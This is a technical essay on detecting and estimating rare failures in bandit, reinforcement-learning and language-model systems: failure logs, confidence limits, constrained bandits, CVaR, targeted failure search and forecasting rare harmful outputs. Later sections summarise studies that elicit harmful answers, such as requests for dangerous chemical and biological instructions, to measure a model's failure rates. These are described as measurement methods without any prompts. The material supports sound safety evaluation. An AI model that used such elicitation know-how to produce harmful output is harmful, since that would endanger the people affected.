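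Batching and prompt sampling can also dilute rare events, even when past rewards aren't discounted. If one of 2,048 attempts in a batch ends in a harmful failure, it gets only 1/2,048 of the weight in the average gradient unless the training algorithm gives it more. A curriculum that rarely samples the prompts where such failures occur reduces their share further.

A designer can separate the two problems by repeating the calculation with γ set to 1. If the harmful choice disappears, discounting was the cause. If it remains, the designer can look for the cause in the score, the averaging or the choice of training examples.

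A replay buffer of unlimited size never deletes the record of an accident, but that record becomes a smaller share of the training data as the buffer grows. Suppose an agent has one accident, then avoids accidents for ten million steps, and each update trains on 32 entries drawn uniformly from the whole history. The accident then comes up only about once in 310,000 updates, and the interval keeps growing. Lipton and colleagues expect a network to forget under these conditions too.

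## Keeping rare failures on record while tracking drift

A program can discount ordinary rewards, which go out of date, while keeping failures in a separate record at full weight. AMSGrad and the danger buffer of Lipton and colleagues already work partly this way, because each keeps one kind of information permanently while the rest of the system forgets.

### A failure log beside the running average

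For each arm, the program keeps a discounted average of rewards and two undiscounted counts, the number of trials n and the number of failures k. It also stores the failing cases themselves, which take little space because they are rare. To choose an arm, it first rules out every arm whose failure rate might be too high, then picks among the rest by discounted average reward. This prevents high ordinary rewards from offsetting failures, which can happen when a failure is treated only as a large negative reward.

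To decide whether a rate might be too high, the program computes an upper confidence limit. This is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures in n trials would happen only 5% of the time. For rare failures it solves

e^(−pn) × (1 + pn + (pn)²/2! + … + (pn)^k/k!) = 0.05

With k = 0 this is the rule of three, and every failure raises the 3.

| Failures so far | Solution for pn | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
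|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 47,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 78,000 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 170,000 |

Suppose a router has sent 100,000 requests to a model, which gave 10 dangerous answers, the last of them 5,000 requests ago. The failure rate estimated from the full log is 1 in 10,000, with an upper limit of 1.7 in 10,000. A discounted average with γ = 0.999 gives about 0.07 in 10,000, because even the latest failure has lost over 99% of its weight. An operator who allows at most 1 in 10,000 would exclude the model if they used the log's upper limit, but allow it if they used the discounted average.

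The main drawback is that new arms are admitted slowly. A new arm has no trials, so it has to pass about 30,000 tests before it serves anyone, and an excluded arm can return only through tests outside live use. The 95% confidence level also holds only if the sample size is fixed before the check. A program that checks after every request needs a wider limit, for the same reason that repeated significance tests give false alarms. The log's lifetime average also changes slowly when the failure rate rises, so the program needs a change detector such as CUSUM as well.

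### Splitting the log by model version

One objection to a permanent record is that failures count against a model even after developers have fixed the fault. If an update removes the problem in the model above, it still takes about 70,000 more clean trials to get the combined record below 1 in 10,000, compared with only 30,000 for a separate log of the new version.

Splitting the log means that every new version starts with no evidence. After 5,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the new version's failure rate is 6 in 10,000, far higher than the old version's 1.7 in 10,000. A developer who releases a version every week and sees 10,000 requests a week will never show that any version's failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. Splitting also requires knowing when the version changed, which an operator may not know if a provider updates a model under the same name.

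Developers can build a record of a new model's failures before release by replaying old traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The new model writes the next reply in logged conversations, and the developers count how often it misbehaves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tested the method on four GPT-5-series models with about 1.3 million conversations, and it finalized its predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at real usage.

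The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 categories of misbehavior whose frequency changed by more than a factor of 1.5. Using deliberately challenging prompts gave the correct direction in only 7, about what guessing would give. The sample is small and includes only behaviors common enough to count. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the method loses resolution as events get rarer. By the rule of three, 100,000 replayed conversations without a failure show only that the rate is below 3 in 100,000.

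The old version's failures are worth keeping even after a split, because they make good test cases for the new version and can help find new failures, as described below.

### A fast average and a slow one

Two averages with different memory lengths can distinguish a low level from a recent fall, which a single average can't do. They require storing only two extra numbers.

Suppose a model's success rate falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.7 over 20,000 requests. An average with a memory length of 1,000 is then about 0.705, with a typical error of 0.01. The rate falls by only 0.005 over that memory length, which is too little to detect from the recent data in that average. An average with a memory length of 10,000 is about 0.743, which looks unremarkable by itself. But the two averages differ by 0.038, nearly four times the typical error, which shows that the rate has been falling.

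Under steady drift, the gap between the two averages settles at the drift per round times the difference in their mean ages, which is 9,000 rounds here. A slow enough decline therefore goes undetected, as with the moving baselines that Helm and colleagues tested. If the decline is 0.000001 per round, for example, the gap never exceeds 0.009, which is about the size of the noise. Detecting a decline this slow requires a third, much longer average or a fixed baseline.

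For rare failures, the undiscounted log can serve as the slow average. Suppose it holds 100 failures in a million trials, and three more occur in the next 1,000. The log's estimate rises only from 1 to 1.03 in 10,000, while an average with a memory length of 1,000 jumps to nearly 30 in 10,000. That jump is hard to interpret alone, because a single failure would take the short average to 10 in 10,000 and it doesn't preserve the normal rate for comparison. At the log's earlier rate, three or more failures would occur in only about one in 6,500 stretches of 1,000 trials, so the cluster deserves attention.

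When the two averages of an arm's reward differ, a program can use the lower one to be cautious. This makes it leave a deteriorating arm quickly and return to a recovered one slowly. It also makes the estimates slightly too low on average, because noise in either average alone can pull the result down but not up. Chen's combined algorithm instead used the larger of two indexes, which makes sense when the aim is to find reward.

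### Constraints and what their guarantees cover

Choosing the right penalty for a failure is hard, since a large enough reward can always outweigh it. A constraint instead sets a requirement that the learner has to meet while it maximizes reward. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The learner has a default arm with mean reward μ₀, and in every round t its total expected reward so far has to be at least

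(1 − α) μ₀ t

where α is the share it may lose. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows:

1. It finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as ordinary UCB would.
2. It adds up pessimistic estimates for every play so far, including this one, and subtracts (1 − α)μ₀t. The result is its budget.
3. If the budget is at least zero, it plays the arm. Otherwise it plays the default.

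With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each default play adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested arm might return no reward, which would reduce the budget by 0.45, so the program plays the default nine times before its first experiment. Wu and colleagues prove that this caution adds regret of order K/(αμ₀), up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can avoid adding regret of that order in the worst case. Saving up a large budget first is simpler, but it multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 here.

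The guarantee covers total reward, not individual plays. If the program plays an arm worth 0.6 for 10,000 rounds, it builds up a budget of 1,500, enough for over 3,300 plays that earn nothing. The constraint would allow those plays, though the confidence bounds would usually steer the program away from such an arm. The main theorem also assumes fixed mean rewards. Another version of the algorithm allows the other arms' rewards to change in any way, because it counts only rewards it has already received. Its regret penalty is larger, and the default arm's reward must still be fixed and known.

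*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) protects each round separately. When the learner has too little evidence, it plays the baseline action with a random change small enough to guarantee an acceptable result. This suits an adjustable quantity such as a dose or a price, but not routing between models, because a router can't send a request to a mixture of 95% of one model and 5% of another.

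Constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) extend the idea to whole episodes. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2022) lets rewards, safety scores and transitions all change within known variation budgets. The agent maximizes reward plus a weight times the safety score. The weight rises when the agent falls short of the safety requirement, and the algorithm regularly restarts its estimates to forget old data. Over M episodes, the total shortfall is of order M^(2/3) or M^(3/4), depending on the setting. For a million episodes, that is 10,000 or about 32,000, leaving out constants and the amount of drift.

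Ding and Lavaei say that single episodes may break the requirement, because the agent can't know in advance how it will change. They bound the sum of the shortfalls, letting a surplus in one episode offset a shortfall in another. This is reasonable for balancing energy supply and demand, one of their examples, but works poorly for accidents. If the limit is 0.01 expected harmful events per episode, an agent that causes none for 99 episodes and is certain to cause one in the hundredth has a total violation of zero.

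Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, prove zero violation under drift, but in the same sense. Their agent aims slightly above the requirement, so that the surplus covers its learning errors. It does this on two time scales, updating its value estimates after every step and the safety weight only once per block of episodes. It can also manage without knowing the variation budget, by using a second bandit to choose settings. The theorem for small state spaces needs at least

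(16√(SAH⁶ι³) / δ)⁵

episodes, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the episode length, δ is how far the requirement can be exceeded, and ι is a logarithmic factor. Even with two states, two actions, one-step episodes and the largest possible δ, this comes to nearly 10³⁸ episodes. The algorithm might well behave safely in shorter runs, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

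More recent work counts only the amounts over the limit, so good episodes no longer cancel bad ones. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) does this under drift, but it compares the agent with a fixed policy, an easier standard than dynamic regret. According to *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), an earlier bandit algorithm keeps both regret and this stricter measure of violation to order √T + C, where C measures how much the rewards and constraints change. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) uses a safety margin that shrinks over time. The method's total violation hardly grows with the length of the run, but its regret is of order T^(5/6), or 100,000 over a million episodes compared with 1,000 for √T. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with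 Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) also prevents one step from offsetting another, but it still allows violations while the agent explores.

All of these bounds apply to expected harm. A policy that is expected to cause 0.005 harmful events per episode satisfies a limit of 0.01 in every episode and still causes about one harmful event every 200 episodes.

An experiment in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) gives some idea of the practical tradeoff under strong drift.

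| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.8 | 119.5 |
| Constraints that adapt | 1.6 | 109.7 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations but reduced the reward by a third. Making them adaptive removed two-thirds of the remaining violations and lowered the reward by another 8%.

### Measuring the worst outcomes

To weigh the severity of failures, a designer can replace the mean with a tail measure. The most common is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%.

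The arm from the previous section gives a reward of 0.6 but does harm scored at −100 once in 10,000 plays. Its mean is 0.59, so it ranks above a safe arm that always gives 0.55. Among the worst 1% of its plays, one in a hundred is harmful, so its CVaR at that level is 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 0.6, or about −0.41. The safe arm's CVaR is 0.55, so ranking by CVaR puts the safe arm first without any change to the scores.

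CVaR needs more data than the mean because it uses only a small share of the outcomes. In 100,000 plays, the arm does harm about 10 times, give or take three. A difference of three changes the mean by about 0.003 but the CVaR by about 0.3, because CVaR averages over the worst 1,000 plays instead of all 100,000. With a short memory, CVaR is no better than the mean at revealing rare harm, because the last 1,000 plays usually contain none, so it makes sense to compute CVaR from the long record.

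*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) mentions two uses of tail measures during training. One group estimated the CVaR of an agent's total cost, and another limited an extreme quantile, the cost that only a tiny share of runs exceeds.

### Searching for failures

With every method so far, testers wait for failures to happen. They can instead search the situations where failures are likely. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, did this for a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After 300,000 episodes of training, the agent fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, so even another 300,000 episodes of random testing might not have revealed a single fall.

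To find failures in the finished agent, the testers used falls from earlier in training, when the agent fell much more often. A second network learned from those falls which starting positions were dangerous, and the testers then ran the finished agent from the positions with the highest predicted risk. The table shows the average number of episodes needed to find one failure, for the median of five agents.

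| Task | Random testing | Guided by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

Including the time to train the predictor, the search for a humanoid failure was about 61 times faster. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the cases that had caused failures in training, starting with the most recent. For the humanoid, this took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing. But it found no failures in driving, and none for one of the five humanoid agents, even though that agent could still fail in other cases. A failure log is therefore more useful for training a predictor than as a fixed list of tests. Both uses assume that a new version fails in ways related to how earlier versions failed.

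A targeted search finds failures more often than they occur in real use. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each result by the case's frequency in real use divided by its frequency in the tests, so overrepresented cases count for less. Suppose 1% of requests are about medication, 10 in 10,000 of those fail, and other requests never fail. The overall failure rate is 0.1 in 10,000, so 10,000 random tests would probably find nothing. If half of the 10,000 tests are about medication, about five fail. Each counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure, which gives the correct rate of 0.1 in 10,000.

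With this method, Uesato and colleagues estimated the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, from 15,000 episodes, where random testing needed 510,000. The method can go wrong if the tester overlooks a kind of failure. If such failures are 1,000 times rarer in the tests than in real use, most test runs contain none and the estimate is too low. In the occasional run that does contain one, that failure gets a weight of 1,000.

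The same correction works in training. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, used a simulator whose rate of rare events they could raise. In one test, it simulated a telecommunications network linking ten cities, where each link failed about once in four years. Their algorithm raised that rate to about once in 54 days and reduced the weight of each failure to match. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while ordinary learning produced noisy estimates and took much longer to reach the same value. The method requires knowing the true failure rate, which a long log can supply. It also assumes that failures don't depend on what the agent does, which makes it better suited to broken cables than to harmful answers.

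### Forecasting failures at larger scale

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment. They use the fact that a prompt which never produces a harmful answer in testing may still have a small chance of doing so. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Their method has three steps:

1. For each test prompt, they estimate the elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability of a specific harmful one.
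2. They take the ten prompts with the highest p and fit a straight line between −ln(−ln p) and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. They extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as the top one in 100,000.

On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the top prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the top prompt in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, the factor is 2/3. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the top prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the top prompt in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have found no failures.

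Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this test, 72% were. Forecasts that are too low are worse for a deployment's safety than forecasts that are too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

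These deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, and another model wrote the prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change what they ask, which is a form of drift. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the forecasts are typically too high, but can be too low if the test prompts miss a rare kind of failure that occurs in deployment.

Several later methods reduce the computation needed for step 1 or make it more realistic. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can express the same instructions in many ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead estimates the probability of any harmful answer by steering a copy of the model toward harmful answers and applying importance sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation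 in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but repeatedly shifts sampling toward partly written answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* estimates how often a model complies with harmful requests by blending it with a variant that has had less safety training, measuring how often the blends comply, and extending the trend back to the original. This took a thirtieth of the samples that direct testing needed, but the trend is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere. The rarest failures remain hard to estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and reports that a search over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest and returns an estimate of zero. An operator should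 log that zero as a search that found nothing, not as a set of clean trials.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast failures after a model's release. The operator could track the highest elicitation probability seen so far in live traffic to gauge how close the model is to its first failure, and refit the forecast line as users' requests change.
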